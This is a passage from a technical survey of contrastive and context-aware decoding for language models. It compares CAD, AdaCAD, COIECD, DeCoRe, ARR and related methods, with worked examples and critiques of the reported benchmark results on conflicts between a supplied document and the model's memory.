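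For two other tasks, a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, drafted an answer and checked its own claims, and the 8B model then wrote the final response from the claims that passed. On QAMParI, where each question has many answers, CAD raised the F1 score from 13.5 to 17.5. The other task was to name people of a given occupation born in a given place. Factual precision, the share of claims that an online search supported, went from 65.9% to 63.6% with CAD, but the margin of error was around 5 points, so there was no detectable difference. Two other 8B models with ordinary decoding, Tulu 3 and Ministral, reached 80.3% and 83.7% on this task, so the choice of model mattered far more than the decoding rule.

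### Earlier forms of the idea

The general method of comparing two distributions predates CAD. In 2015, dialogue researchers proposed ranking replies by their mutual information with the user's message, so that a system would give fewer generic replies.

*Coherence boosting* (Whitammer, Wang and Jojic, 2021) contrasted a model's predictions given the whole preceding text with its predictions given only the last part. In one example, a speaker introduces herself as Natasha, and a few lines later the other speaker asks for her name again. Given the whole conversation, the model assigned "Natasha" a probability of 1.7%, just behind "Alex" at 1.9%. Given only the end, it assigned "Natasha" 0.0042%. The method raised the full-text probability to the power 1.5 and multiplied it by the short-text probability to the power −0.5, which is CAD's formula with α at 0.5. This raised "Natasha" to 20.5%,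 compared with 2.2% for "Alex".

They also found that larger models needed less correction. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best correction strength was 0.6 for the smallest GPT-2 model and 0.2 for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Shi and colleagues found that larger models gained more from CAD, but this difference is probably due to the tests. LAMBADA measures whether a model uses distant text, which larger models do better. In NQ-Swap and MemoTrap, a memorized answer conflicts with the text, and larger models have memorized more.

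van der Poel, Cotterell and Meister (2022), in *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, brought the idea to faithful summaries. They scored each token by

$$\log p_c(t) - \lambda \log p_m(t)$$

but subtracted the second term only when the model was uncertain about the next token, because unsupported content tended to start at those moments. For their weaker model, subtracting it at every step cut ROUGE-L by 3.1%, while subtracting it only under uncertainty cut it by about 1%. The two factuality scores disagreed: one rose and the other fell.

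This score helps interpret CAD's α. Taking the logarithm of CAD's formula and dividing by 1 + α gives the same score with λ = α/(1 + α), and doesn't change the order of the tokens. An α of 0.5 corresponds to a λ of one third, and an α of 1 to one half. As α grows, λ approaches 1, where the score depends only on the ratio of a token's probability with the context to its probability without it.

Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) gave an example of what goes wrong at that extreme in *Contrastive Decoding*. They compared a large "expert" model with a small "amateur" one, reasoning that small models produce dull and repetitive text more often. The expert gave the token "NetMessage", which made no sense in the sentence they were continuing, a probability of about 3 in a billion. The amateur gave it only 8 in 100 trillion, so it had the highest ratio of expert to amateur probability among the candidates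 they compared. To prevent this, they considered only tokens with at least a tenth of the probability of the expert's top choice.

CAD's formula has no such filter, but multiplying by p_c has some of the same effect. If a document produced the same two probabilities for a token, the product would be about 0.0001 at α = 1, which is negligible. At α = 2 it would be about 4, while a token with the same probability in both runs can't exceed 1. A large α is therefore risky without a filter.

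The closest relative of CAD comes from image generation. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, worked with diffusion models, which make an image by removing noise from it in many steps. At each step, the network estimates the noise ε once with a description or label c, such as a breed of dog, and once without it, and combines the two estimates:

$$\tilde\epsilon = (1+w)\,\epsilon(z, c) - w\,\epsilon(z)$$

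Here z is the noisy image, and w corresponds to α. Higher values of w improve quality but reduce variety. The network has to learn to work without a label, so Ho and Salimans removed the label at random during training. Language models don't need this step because they already learn to continue texts of any length.

*Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (Sanchez, Fan and colleagues, 2023) adapted the image method to language models and arrived at the same formula as CAD, with γ in place of 1 + α, but applied it to the whole prompt instead of a document. With γ at 1.5, LLaMA-7B's accuracy on LAMBADA rose from 73.6% to 81.3%. On TriviaQA without documents, where the answer has to come from memory, the scores of all four LLaMA models fell, from 56.0 to 52.7 for the 7B model. Emphasizing the prompt may weaken recall, but that can't be the whole explanation, because all four models also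 did worse on BoolQ, whose yes/no questions come with a passage.

### Two runs and access to the scores

The main drawback of CAD is that the model has to compute two sets of scores for every token, one with the context and one without. Leaving out the context saves time only on reading the prompt. Sanchez and colleagues estimate that the method almost doubles the computation. In Xu's timing test, CAD took about 1.8 times as long per token (0.077 seconds versus 0.042). Li and colleagues avoided most of the extra computation by pairing a 13-billion-parameter expert with an amateur model of only 125 million parameters. CAD can't use a smaller second model, because it needs the same model's scores without the document. Sanchez and colleagues argue that the extra computation can still be worthwhile, because on their benchmarks the gain was about as large as that from doubling the number of parameters.

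CAD also requires access to the model's logits. Software has to combine the logits from both runs to choose each token, then feed that token back into each run. Anyone who runs an open model on their own machines can do this, but companies that sell access to a closed model often return only the text or the probabilities of a few top tokens.

A partial list of tokens can distort the results. This happened at some settings when Whitammer and colleagues tested GPT-3, because OpenAI's interface returned only the 100 highest-scoring tokens. In the Natasha example, the name ranked 3,358th in the run with the short text, so a list of 100 would have left it out. The software could have determined only that its probability was below that of the last token listed. CAD is meant to promote tokens like this, which the model hardly considers until it reads the context.

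## Can the strength of the contrast be set token by token?

CAD applies the same contrast strength, α, to every token of every answer. But a document changes the model's predictions a lot at some tokens and hardly at all at others. Where the model prefers the same answer with and without the document, there is no conflict to resolve, and extra contrast can't improve the answer but may damage it. Several later methods therefore estimate how much contrast to apply to each token, or at least to each question.

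### Damage where the sources agree

Suppose the earlier question about Argentina's World Cups comes with an older article that lists only the wins of 1978 and 1986 and often mentions Diego Maradona. The article and the model's memory agree on "Two", which has a probability of 0.90 with or without the article, but the article raises the probability of "Maradona" from 0.002 to 0.05. At α = 1, CAD multiplies each token's probability with the article by the ratio of that probability to the one without it. "Two" has a ratio of 1, so its score stays at 0.90, but "Maradona" scores 0.05 × 25 = 1.25 and becomes the answer.

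Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024; not the Wang and colleagues who studied chat templates) found similar errors in *AdaCAD*. When they gave Llama3-70B the CN Tower's Wikipedia article and asked how many steps the tower has, the model with CAD wrote about two men who had climbed the stairs. On TriviaQA with accurate documents, CAD at α = 1 cut Llama3-8B's exact match from 85.7% to 40.2%, though some of that drop may be due to changes in wording.

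NQ-Synth was built to isolate the effect. Llama3-70B answered 500 questions without a document, and its answers replaced the original ones in the passages, so that passage and memory agreed even when the answer was wrong. CAD lowered accuracy on NQ-Synth from 88.2% to 64.0%. It also reordered the 20 most likely tokens about equally on NQ-Synth and on the conflicting passages of NQ-Swap, with rank correlations to the original order of 0.57 and 0.56.

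### Contrast only for close calls

*Discerning and Resolving Knowledge Conflicts through Adaptive Decoding with Contextual Information-Entropy Constraint* (Yuan, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proposes COIECD, a method that uses entropy to sort tokens into conflicting and non-conflicting ones. Entropy measures how uncertain a distribution is, so it is low when one token dominates and high when many are plausible. Text that is natural for a model was observed to stay within a narrow band of entropy, so COIECD treats tokens outside the band as signs of conflict.

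For each token they take its surprise given the document, I(t) = −log p_c(t), and subtract H_m, the entropy of the distribution without the document. They then apply softmax to the differences:

$$p_\delta(t) = \mathrm{softmax}\big[I(t) - H_m\big]$$

The band runs from 1/λ times the smallest value to λ times the largest, with λ set to 0.25. If only one token falls below the lower limit, they drop that limit, because a single such token means the model is confident. The score of each token is then

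$$\log \pi(t) = \begin{cases} \log p_m(t) + \alpha\, g(t) & \text{inside the band} \\ \log p_c(t) + \alpha\, g(t) & \text{outside it} \end{cases}$$

where g(t) = log p_c(t) − log p_m(t). At α = 1, the value in their experiments, the first line reduces to log p_c(t), which is ordinary decoding, and the second is CAD.

H_m is one number shared by all tokens at a given step, so softmax cancels it, leaving p_δ(t) proportional to 1/p_c(t). A token therefore falls below the lower limit when its probability with the document is more than a quarter of the top token's. The upper limit catches only the least likely tokens in the vocabulary, which hardly matter. Taken literally, the published formulas apply contrast only when at least two tokens are in close competition, and they don't use the run without the document to detect conflicts. Yuan and colleagues' ablation fits this reading. With one kind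 of random sampling, LLaMA2-13B scored 46.2% on Natural Questions with both limits, 46.1% without the upper one and 44.1% without the lower one, against 43.8% for ordinary decoding.

COIECD gets both Argentina cases right. With the newer document, "Two" at 0.5 and "Three" at 0.4 are close in probability, so both receive the contrast and "Three" becomes the top choice. With the older article, no other token is close to "Two" at 0.90, so "Two" remains the answer. But if a document raised "Three" from 0.005 to 0.10 and left "Two" at 0.85, COIECD would make no adjustment, while CAD at α = 1 would switch to "Three".

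Yuan and colleagues used ordinary datasets as well as altered ones, and split the questions by whether the model's own answer conflicted with the passage. On Natural Questions, for LLaMA2-13B, exact match changed as follows:

| Decoding | Memory agrees | Memory conflicts | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.1 | 38.5 | 46.5 |
| CAD | 67.5 | 40.5 | 46.8 |
| COIECD | 72.4 | 39.9 | 47.4 |

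COIECD avoids most of CAD's damage, but its overall gain over ordinary decoding is about one point. With a retriever's top-ranked passage instead of the ideal one, the gain disappeared on questions the model could not answer unaided (16.84% against 16.80%). On StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions, COIECD still lowered the score by 5.7 points where memory and passage agreed.

### Strength from the distance between distributions

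AdaCAD replaces the two categories with a continuous scale. At each token it sets α to the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) between the distributions with and without the document. If a(t) is the average of p_c(t) and p_m(t), then

$$\mathrm{JSD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_t p_c(t)\log_2\frac{p_c(t)}{a(t)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_t p_m(t)\log_2\frac{p_m(t)}{a(t)}$$

It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no token in common. With α set to this value, the contrast nearly vanishes when the document barely changes the distribution.

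For the newer Argentina document, the probability of "Three" rises from 0.1 to 0.4 and that of "Two" falls from 0.8 to 0.5, while everything else stays at 0.1. The averages across the two runs are 0.25, 0.65 and 0.1. The first sum is 0.4 log₂(0.4/0.25) + 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.65), or 0.082. The second is 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.25) + 0.8 log₂(0.8/0.65), or 0.107. Their average is 0.095. The same calculation gives 0.026 for the older article.

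| Case | With the document | Without it | JSD | CAD at α = 1 | AdaCAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older article, sources agree | Two 0.90, Maradona 0.05 | Two 0.90, Maradona 0.002 | 0.026 | Maradona | Two |
| Newer document, mild conflict | Two 0.50, Three 0.40 | Two 0.80, Three 0.10 | 0.095 | Three | Two |
| Newer document, sharp conflict | Two 0.50, Three 0.45 | Two 0.98, Three 0.01 | 0.263 | Three | Three |

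AdaCAD prevents the Maradona error and fixes the sharp conflict, but it leaves the outdated answer in place in the mild one. "Three" needed an α of about 0.12 to overtake "Two", and the divergence set it to only 0.095. AdaCAD does worse when the model ignores the document entirely. If "Two" has probability 0.99 both with and without the document, the divergence is close to zero, as it would be if the document supported that answer.

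The results show the same caution. The following are exact-match scores for Llama3-70B:

| Decoding | NQ-Swap (conflict) | NQ-Synth (agreement) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51.6 | 88.2 |
| CAD, α = 1 | 79.6 | 64.0 |
| COIECD | 50.8 | 83.6 |
| AdaCAD | 62.8 | 86.4 |

AdaCAD kept nearly all the accuracy that CAD lost on agreeing passages and got about 40% of CAD's gain on conflicting ones. The highest α within an answer averaged 0.45 on NQ-Swap, where passages conflict with the model's memory, and 0.28 on NQ-Synth, which is lower but still well above zero even though there is no conflict.

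Across four models and six question-answering sets, Wang and colleagues report an average gain of 14.2 points over CAD, 4.8 over COIECD and 2.4 over ordinary decoding. Part of the margin over COIECD appears to come from an arithmetic error. Three of the averages listed for Mistral-7B are about three points higher than the averages calculated from the individual scores, and correcting them reduces the margin to about 4.0. More importantly, almost all of the gain over ordinary decoding comes from NQ-Swap. On the other five sets, which use unaltered documents or tables, the average difference is about 0.2 points.

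They also tuned CAD's α separately for each of those five sets, using Llama3-8B. With the best values, 0.25 or 0.5, CAD averaged 59.2%, compared with 62.6% for AdaCAD and 62.9% for ordinary decoding. For mostly accurate documents and a model of this kind, the evidence favors AdaCAD over CAD but not over ordinary decoding.

For summaries, Wang and colleagues set a minimum α of 0.3, because the first tokens are usually generic and the divergence starts low. On TofuEval, which asks for summaries of one topic in a meeting or conversation, an automatic measure of consistency with the source rose from 76.7 to 85.1 with Llama3-70B. CAD with a fixed α of 0.5 reached 83.9, so most of the improvement did not depend on adjusting α for each token.

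*CoCoA* (2025) argues that a symmetric measure like JSD can miss sharp shifts among unlikely tokens. It uses the Rényi divergence instead, which for two distributions P and Q has the general form

$$D_a(P\,\|\,Q) = \frac{1}{a-1}\log\sum_t P(t)^a\, Q(t)^{1-a}$$

The order a controls which differences count most, and a value below 1 gives more weight to low-probability tokens. *CoCoA* combines this with the entropy gap (the entropy without the document minus the entropy with it) and a measure of how sharply the distribution with the document peaks. A large positive gap means the document made the model more certain, and the method treats a small or negative gap as a sign that the document had little influence.

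The gap alone would be misleading. In the mild Argentina conflict, reading the document raises the model's entropy from 0.92 to 1.36 bits because the two answers are now nearly tied. The gap is therefore negative, even though the document quadrupled the probability of "Three". The divergence reflects this change, which is a good reason to use both measures. Giving unlikely tokens more weight also has a drawback, since "Maradona" was an unlikely token.

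### Signals from attention

Other methods look for conflict inside the network. Each layer of a transformer computes attention in many parallel units called heads, each with its own weights over the earlier tokens.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding*, trained a small classifier to predict from these weights whether a question involves a conflict. If it predicts none, the model decodes greedily. Otherwise the method applies CAD's kind of contrast with

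$$\alpha_{\mathrm{adj}} = \frac{\alpha}{1+\lambda \hat s}$$

where ŝ is meant to measure how much the model relies on the context, averaged over all heads. With α and λ both set to 1, the strength stays between 0.5 and 1, so the adjustment by token is narrow. The printed formula for ŝ also doesn't match its purpose. It divides attention to the model's own output by the total, so it rises as attention moves away from the context. Either the formula contains a misprint, or the method weakens the contrast when it should strengthen it.

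Zhou and colleagues report average gains of 6.9 to 14.5 points over ordinary decoding across six datasets, depending on the model, with GPT-4o as the grader. One of the datasets, their own ConflictKG, has 4,466 items, some with conflict and some without. On it, Llama2-7B scored 77.5% with CAD, 78.6% with the new method without its classifier, and 81.1% with the full method. Most of the improvement over CAD here therefore comes from the classifier, which decides when to use contrast at all.

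On the ConflictKG items without a conflict, the full method scored 87.3% and greedy decoding 78.1%, a gap that is hard to explain. Zhou and colleagues attribute the gain to the classifier sending such items to greedy decoding, but that can't raise a score above greedy's own. The gain has to come from items that the classifier labelled as conflicts. The classifier also transfers imperfectly. When they trained it on NQ-Swap and tested it on ConflictKG, accuracy fell to 76.9%, slightly below plain CAD.

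In *Dynamic Attention-Guided Context Decoding for Mitigating Context Faithfulness Hallucinations*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) avoid the second run. They found that when a model answered wrongly despite having a good passage, the first token of the right answer was among its top ten candidates in 66% of cases. They then trained a classifier on attention weights to identify which passage tokens the model was using. It needed only 100 labelled examples and separated used tokens from unused ones almost perfectly. The examples came from questions the model got wrong without the passage and right with it, so the classifier learned only from correct passages.

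At each step the method adds to the original probabilities P:

$$P' = P + \alpha\, H_{\mathrm{norm}}(P)\, U_{\mathrm{top}}$$

Each token gains α × H_norm × U_top, where H_norm is the model's uncertainty scaled between 0 and 1, and U_top spreads a bonus over the used passage tokens that are among the model's ten likeliest candidates. The researchers set α to 2 for base models and 4 for instruction-tuned ones. They measured an average uncertainty of 0.36 for wrong answers. At that level, a token with 80% of the bonus in a base model would gain 2 × 0.36 × 0.8, or about 0.58, which is enough to overturn most close decisions. When the model is confident, it gets almost no adjustment, even if it is ignoring the passage.

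Huang and colleagues report relative gains of 17.67% for base models and 2.25% for instruction-tuned ones. Exact match over seven datasets rose by about 8.2 and 1.3 percentage points, respectively. The smaller gain matters more for current use, since most people use instruction-tuned models.

### A bonus for words in the document

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Fidelity Boosting*, borrowed an idea from watermarking, in which software slightly raises the scores of chosen words so that a detector can later recognize the text. Here the chosen words are those in the source document. The simplest version adds a fixed bonus δ to the logit of each. A second version scales the bonus by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which the published algorithm computes once per question:

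$$\delta(D) = \delta_{\min} + (\delta_{\max} - \delta_{\min})\, D$$

The third gives more of that bonus to source words that receive more attention and resemble the rest of the document in meaning.

After reading the altered passage about the First World War, the model in the earlier example had logits of 4 for "Germany" and 3 for "Taiwan". A bonus of 2 for "Taiwan" would change the answer to "Taiwan". But every other word in the passage gets the bonus too, and the logit of the memorized answer never falls. If the passage also mentioned Germany, both logits would rise by 2 and the answer would still be "Germany".

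The results fit this. On NQ-Synth the third version was the most accurate for all three models, with 73.4% for Llama3-8B against 66.8% for CAD. On NQ-Swap it scored 32.4%, against 58.5% for CAD and 86.5% for AdaCAD. Zhang and colleagues conclude that their method suits passages that complement what the model knows, and that methods that suppress memory work better in direct conflicts. Their main tables leave out ordinary decoding, so they don't show how much accuracy the bonus adds.

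Methods that raise the probability only of words found in the document also can't favor an answer that doesn't appear there. The document in the Argentina example lists three years but may not contain the word "three". If it doesn't, CAD can still favor "Three" because it compares the runs with and without the document, but neither a source-word bonus nor Huang and colleagues' method could raise that word's probability.

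### Contrast with a damaged copy

Gema, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *DeCoRe*, keep the document in both runs and damage the model in one of them. They hide a sentence in a long text and record which attention heads copy from it. They then switch off the heads that do this most often, called retrieval heads, and contrast the normal model with the impaired one:

$$\log p(t) \propto (1+\alpha)\log p_{\mathrm{base}}(t) - \alpha \log p_{\mathrm{masked}}(t)$$

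The adaptive version sets α to the entropy of the normal model's distribution, so the contrast grows with the model's uncertainty. The method also works on questions without a document, because the second run doesn't depend on removing one.

Llama3-8B-Instruct's score on NQ-Swap rose from 60.6% to 66.1%, compared with 74.2% for CAD. The model gained one point on ordinary questions with a document, and its accuracy on MemoTrap rose from 65.9% to 74.1%. On MuSiQue, which requires combining several documents, its score rose from 69.8% to 74.5% when it reasoned step by step, slightly more than with CAD. Recall without documents barely changed. Gema and colleagues say their method improves every faithfulness task, but on IFEval, a test of following instructions such as length limits, the adaptive version lowered the smaller model's score from 70.2% to 68.4%.

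### Computation and access

| Method | Model runs per token | Needs besides the logits |
|---|---|---|
| COIECD, AdaCAD, CoCoA | two | nothing |
| Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding | one if it predicts no conflict, otherwise two | attention weights, labelled conflicts |
| Context-Fidelity Boosting | one, plus a single run without the document for the adaptive versions | attention weights and token embeddings for the third version |
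| Attention-guided decoding | one | attention weights, about 100 labelled examples |
| DeCoRe | two | the ability to switch off heads, a test to find them |

Like CAD, these methods don't work through an interface that returns only text. On 1,000 NQ-Swap questions, Zhou and colleagues measured 0.50 seconds per question for CAD, 0.52 for AdaCAD, 0.96 for their own method and 2.4 for COIECD. COIECD needs no more model runs than CAD, so its longer time probably reflects the implementation. Nearly every NQ-Swap question involves a conflict, so Zhou and colleagues' method can rarely save time by decoding greedily. Zhang and colleagues also compare the computation each method needs, but their estimate for CAD appears to omit its second run, which would make it far too low.

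Accuracy comparisons between these papers are even less reliable, because the same baseline scores very differently from one paper to another. On NQ-Swap, CAD raised LLaMA2-13B's accuracy from 54.9% to 80.4% in Wang and colleagues' test, but only from 49.02% to 49.07% in Huang and colleagues'. COIECD scored between 51% and 60% in Wang and colleagues' test and between 1.5% and 6.3% in Zhang and colleagues'. Zhang's group used instruction-tuned models and random sampling, which may explain some of the gap, but scores this low suggest a faulty setup.

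### Adjustment in one direction

Almost all of these methods can only increase the model's reliance on context relative to ordinary decoding. On the scale that Jiang and colleagues use, where 0 ignores the document and 1 is ordinary decoding, AdaCAD stays between 1 and 2. The source-word bonus and attention-guided decoding only raise the scores of words in the document. COIECD always favors the document for conflicting tokens. For non-conflicting tokens, its formula would give a value below 1 if α were below 1, but it never does at the tested α of 1.

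None of the signals depends on whether the document is true. If Argentina had won only two World Cups and a false article claimed three, the same probabilities would produce the same divergence of 0.095 and the same push toward "Three". That push counts as success on NQ-Swap, but Huang and colleagues list misleading documents among the problems their method leaves open.

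## What happens to contrastive decoding when the context is wrong?

AdaCAD, COIECD and CoCoA can't distinguish a true document from a false one. Jiang and colleagues worked out how this affects the answer when the document is false, tested the decoders on false documents, and proposed a method that can weaken the document's influence as well as strengthen it.

### One formula for every weighting

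As before, p_m is the model's distribution over next tokens without the document and p_c is its distribution with it. Jiang and colleagues combine the two with a single number, τ:

$$q_\tau(t) = \frac{1}{Z}\; p_m(t)^{1-\tau}\; p_c(t)^{\tau}$$

Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Varying τ gives a set of distributions called the power family. As in the earlier account of CAD, τ = 0 gives the answer from memory alone, τ = 1 gives ordinary decoding with the document, and τ = 1 + α gives CAD. Values between 0 and 1 mix the two sources (interpolation). Above 1 (extrapolation), the exponent on p_m is negative, so being likely without the document lowers a token's probability.

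AdaCAD and COIECD never go below 1 at their usual settings. CoCoA is harder to classify because its published formula keeps τ between 0 and 1, but Jiang and colleagues found that the public code adds another contrast term and amounts to a constant 1.5.

Two theorems describe what the formula optimizes. Both use the Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(q‖p) = Σ q log(q/p), which measures how far a distribution q lies from another distribution p. For τ between 0 and 1, q_τ is the distribution closest to p_m among all those within a set distance of p_c. For τ above 1, it is the distribution that minimizes

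$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_c) - \eta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_m), \qquad \eta = 1 - \frac{1}{\tau}$$

The second term rewards distance from memory. With CAD at α = 1, τ is 2 and η is one half, so one unit of distance from memory offsets half a unit of distance from the document's distribution. The theorems hold whether the document or the model's memory is right.

### Where the answer flips

Take two candidate tokens, one true and one false. Let m be the true token's lead in logits without the document, and c its lead with the document. The lead under the power family is

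$$L(\tau) = (1-\tau)\,m + \tau\,c$$

This is a straight line that passes through m at τ = 0 and c at τ = 1, and continues at the same slope beyond. The preferred token changes where the line crosses zero:

$$\tau^* = \frac{m}{m-c}$$

In a correction case, where memory is wrong, suppose m is −3 and c is +2. The flip comes at −3/−5, or 0.6. In a resistance case, where the document is wrong, suppose m is +3 and c is −2. The flip comes at 3/5, which is also 0.6.

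| τ | True answer's lead, correction | True answer's lead, resistance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (memory alone) | −3 | +3 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| 1 (ordinary decoding) | +2 | −2 |
| 2 (CAD, α = 1) | +7 | −7 |

In both states, the line changes sign between τ = 0 and τ = 1, so the threshold lies in that range. Raising τ past the threshold makes the true answer win in the correction case but lose in the resistance case. In the agreement case, m and c are both positive, so the true answer stays ahead for every τ between 0 and 1.

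These mirror-image numbers are the hardest case. If a model holds its wrong beliefs weakly and its right ones firmly, a fixed τ can sometimes handle both. A correction case with m = −1 and c = +4 flips to the right answer at τ = 0.2, and a resistance case with m = +6 and c = −2 flips to the wrong answer at τ = 0.75, so τ = 0.5 gets both right. The algebra doesn't prove that every fixed τ does badly, because performance depends on how these thresholds are spread across real questions.

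The result for correction also depends on a definition, which assumes that the model already prefers the right answer after reading the document. Ordinary decoding is enough in such cases, although Jiang and colleagues say that correction requires a τ above 1. The earlier Argentina example doesn't meet this definition. The document is accurate, but "Two" still leads "Three" after the model reads it, and "Three" takes the lead at τ = 1.12. Shi and colleagues built CAD for cases like this one.

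Mixing keeps the lead between any two tokens between its values with and without the document, but it doesn't limit each token's probability in the same way, so a third token can win. Suppose the model gives "Germany" 0.60, "Taiwan" 0.01 and "The" 0.39 without the document, and "Germany" 0.01, "Taiwan" 0.60 and "The" 0.39 with it. At τ = 0.5, "The" rises to about 0.72. Mixing can therefore change how an answer begins, which matters when answers are graded by exact match.

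### Answers that run on or stop short

The same line determines whether the model ends its answer or adds another word. Suppose the model has written "Sudan", which is a complete answer. The stop token leads the next word by 3 without the document but only by 1 with it, because the document makes a longer sentence more likely. Ordinary decoding stops there. CAD at α = 1 applies the document's effect twice, so the lead becomes 3 − 2 × 2, or −1, and the model keeps writing.

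CAD can also end an answer too soon. If the model has written "Greenland" and the word "shark" leads the stop token by 3 without the document and by 1 with it, CAD puts the stop token ahead and the answer ends at "Greenland". When τ is between 0 and 1, the lead stays between these two values, but above 1 it moves further outside that range as τ grows.

Jiang and colleagues found both errors. Asked which country has the most pyramids, Llama3-8B answered "Sudan" at τ = 0.75, but at τ = 2 it copied the passage's sentence about the country's 200 to 255 known pyramids. Qwen2.5-7B shortened "Greenland shark" to "Greenland" and "Alexander Fleming" to "Alexander". Mistral-7B produced rows of underscores and fragments of web boilerplate, which fits the earlier warning that a large α can promote very unlikely tokens. In agreement cases, raising τ from 0.75 to 2 cut exact match from 82% to 21% for Llama3-8B,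 from 87% to 36% for Qwen and from 81% to 25% for Mistral.

The paper attributes Qwen's short answers to the high probability its memory gives to stopping. The formula implies the opposite, since when τ is above 1, a token that is likely from memory loses probability. For an answer to stop early, the document must have raised the odds of stopping. The theorem fits the errors, but the paper's explanation of why each model fails differently does not follow from it.

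### Testing each state separately

TriState-Bench starts with 6,471 facts about people, places and scientific terms. Jiang and colleagues drew the subjects from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia, because a language model asked to invent questions tends to pick famous subjects. Each fact has a question phrased three ways, an accurate passage, and a false passage that replaces the answer with another of the same type. For each model, the researchers then test its answers without a passage, as described earlier, and build 400 correction, 400 resistance and 400 agreement items.

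The belief check accepts a right answer anywhere in the model's reply, but the later scores require an exact match. Without a passage, Mistral-7B scored only 71.75% on facts for which it had passed the belief check, so some of the loss in every state comes from wording.

The prompt also tells the model to answer using only the references. In a resistance item, a model that obeys this instruction names John Adams as the first president, and the benchmark marks it wrong. Such instructions strongly affect which source a model uses, so a low resistance score combines the effects of obeying the instruction and being misled by the document. The run without a document omits the instruction, so the contrast between the runs also includes the instruction's effect.

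### A gate that can turn back toward memory

Adaptive Regime Routing (ARR), the new method, chooses τ for each token in two steps. A gate compares the highest probability in each distribution. If the top token is more probable with the document than without it, τ goes above 1, and otherwise it goes below. The distance from 1 is the Jensen-Shannon divergence s, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, as in AdaCAD:

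$$\tau = \begin{cases} 1 + s & \text{if } \max_t p_c(t) > \max_t p_m(t) \\ 1 - s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The gate compares top probabilities, using confidence as a sign of which source is right. Wang and colleagues tested an earlier method, ConfCD, that sets CAD's α by the same comparison. ConfCD always pushes toward the document, whereas ARR can also pull back from it.

The table applies the rule to three cases with invented probabilities. In the first two, the model assigns 0.90 to "Washington" and 0.05 to "Adams" without a passage, then receives a false passage naming Adams as the first president. The third is the Argentina question with the newer, accurate document.

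| Case | Without the document | With the document | s | τ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False passage, hesitant reading | Washington 0.90, Adams 0.05 | Washington 0.20, Adams 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.58 | Washington (right) |
| False passage, confident reading | Washington 0.90, Adams 0.05 | Washington 0.03, Adams 0.95 | 0.73 | 1.73 | Adams (wrong) |
| Accurate document, hesitant reading | Two 0.80, Three 0.10 | Two 0.50, Three 0.40 | 0.095 | 0.905 | Two (wrong) |

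In the first row, ordinary decoding would answer "Adams", and ARR gives the right answer because 0.58 is below 0.70, where the answer flips. In the second row, the top probability rises from 0.90 to 0.95, so the method strengthens a false answer that was already the most likely. In the third row, an accurate document lowers the model's confidence, and the method moves slightly back toward an outdated memory.

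Jiang and colleagues tested how well four possible gates separate correction from resistance. Checking whether the two runs prefer different tokens did barely better than chance, and a cutoff on the divergence did somewhat better. The two best gates used signals of confidence, one checking whether the document lowers the model's entropy and the other whether it raises the top probability.

### Results in each state

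Fixed values of τ behave as the line predicts. These are exact-match scores for Llama3-8B:

| Decoding | Correction | Resistance | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No document (τ = 0) | 2.00 | 91.50 | 91.00 |
| τ = 0.25 | 10.50 | 71.00 | 92.50 |
| τ = 0.5 | 40.75 | 42.50 | 89.25 |
| τ = 0.75 | 70.50 | 17.75 | 81.75 |
| Greedy (τ = 1) | 59.50 | 4.50 | 64.75 |
| CAD, α = 0.25 (τ = 1.25) | 44.50 | 1.50 | 41.50 |
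| CAD, α = 1 (τ = 2) | 21.75 | 0.75 | 21.25 |
| ARR | 75.00 | 33.25 | 76.75 |

AdaCAD scored 3.25 on resistance, COIECD 1.75 and CoCoA 1.00. ARR did far better at 33.25, but still well below the 91.50 that the same model scored without the passage.

The best evidence for the gate is that ARR improves on the trade-off between correction and resistance that fixed values of τ produce. With τ fixed at 0.5, Qwen2.5-7B scored 31.25 in correction and 12.50 in resistance, compared with 85.75 and 15.75 under ARR. The comparison of top probabilities must therefore carry some information about which source is right.

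Part of ARR's gain for Llama3-8B probably comes from how the answers are worded. Giving memory a quarter of the weight (τ = 0.75) raised correction from 59.50 to 70.50, but the model's memory is wrong on these items, so it can't have supplied the right answers. More likely, the run without a passage favors short replies, which score better on exact match.

CoCoA's scores look unreliable as a baseline. If its code amounts to using a constant τ of 1.5, its scores should match those of CAD at α = 0.5. They match exactly on Llama2-13B, but on Mistral-7B CoCoA scored 32.00 in agreement and CAD scored 73.25.

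### The cost on accurate documents

Jiang and colleagues' tables only partly support their claim that ARR improves resistance without sacrificing correction or agreement. Each cell below gives exact match for greedy decoding, then for ARR.

| Model | Correction | Resistance | Agreement | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 59.50 → 75.00 | 4.50 → 33.25 | 64.75 → 76.75 | 31.61 → 36.37 |
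| Mistral-7B | 91.25 → 88.00 | 5.25 → 22.50 | 82.75 → 82.00 | 39.25 → 36.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.50 → 85.75 | 1.00 → 15.75 | 86.00 → 88.25 | 60.35 → 48.38 |
| Llama2-13B | 86.50 → 84.25 | 1.75 → 17.00 | 93.75 → 93.75 | 46.54 → 43.43 |

Correction fell by 2 to 4 points on three of the four models, which is 9 to 15 questions out of 400, while agreement held up. The larger drop was on Natural Questions, where the passages are accurate and Qwen lost 12 points. Its F1 score also fell, from 70.87 to 61.20, so wording alone is unlikely to explain the drop. The gate may have pulled Qwen back toward memory whenever the passage made its predictions less certain, as in the Argentina row, but Jiang and colleagues did not test this.

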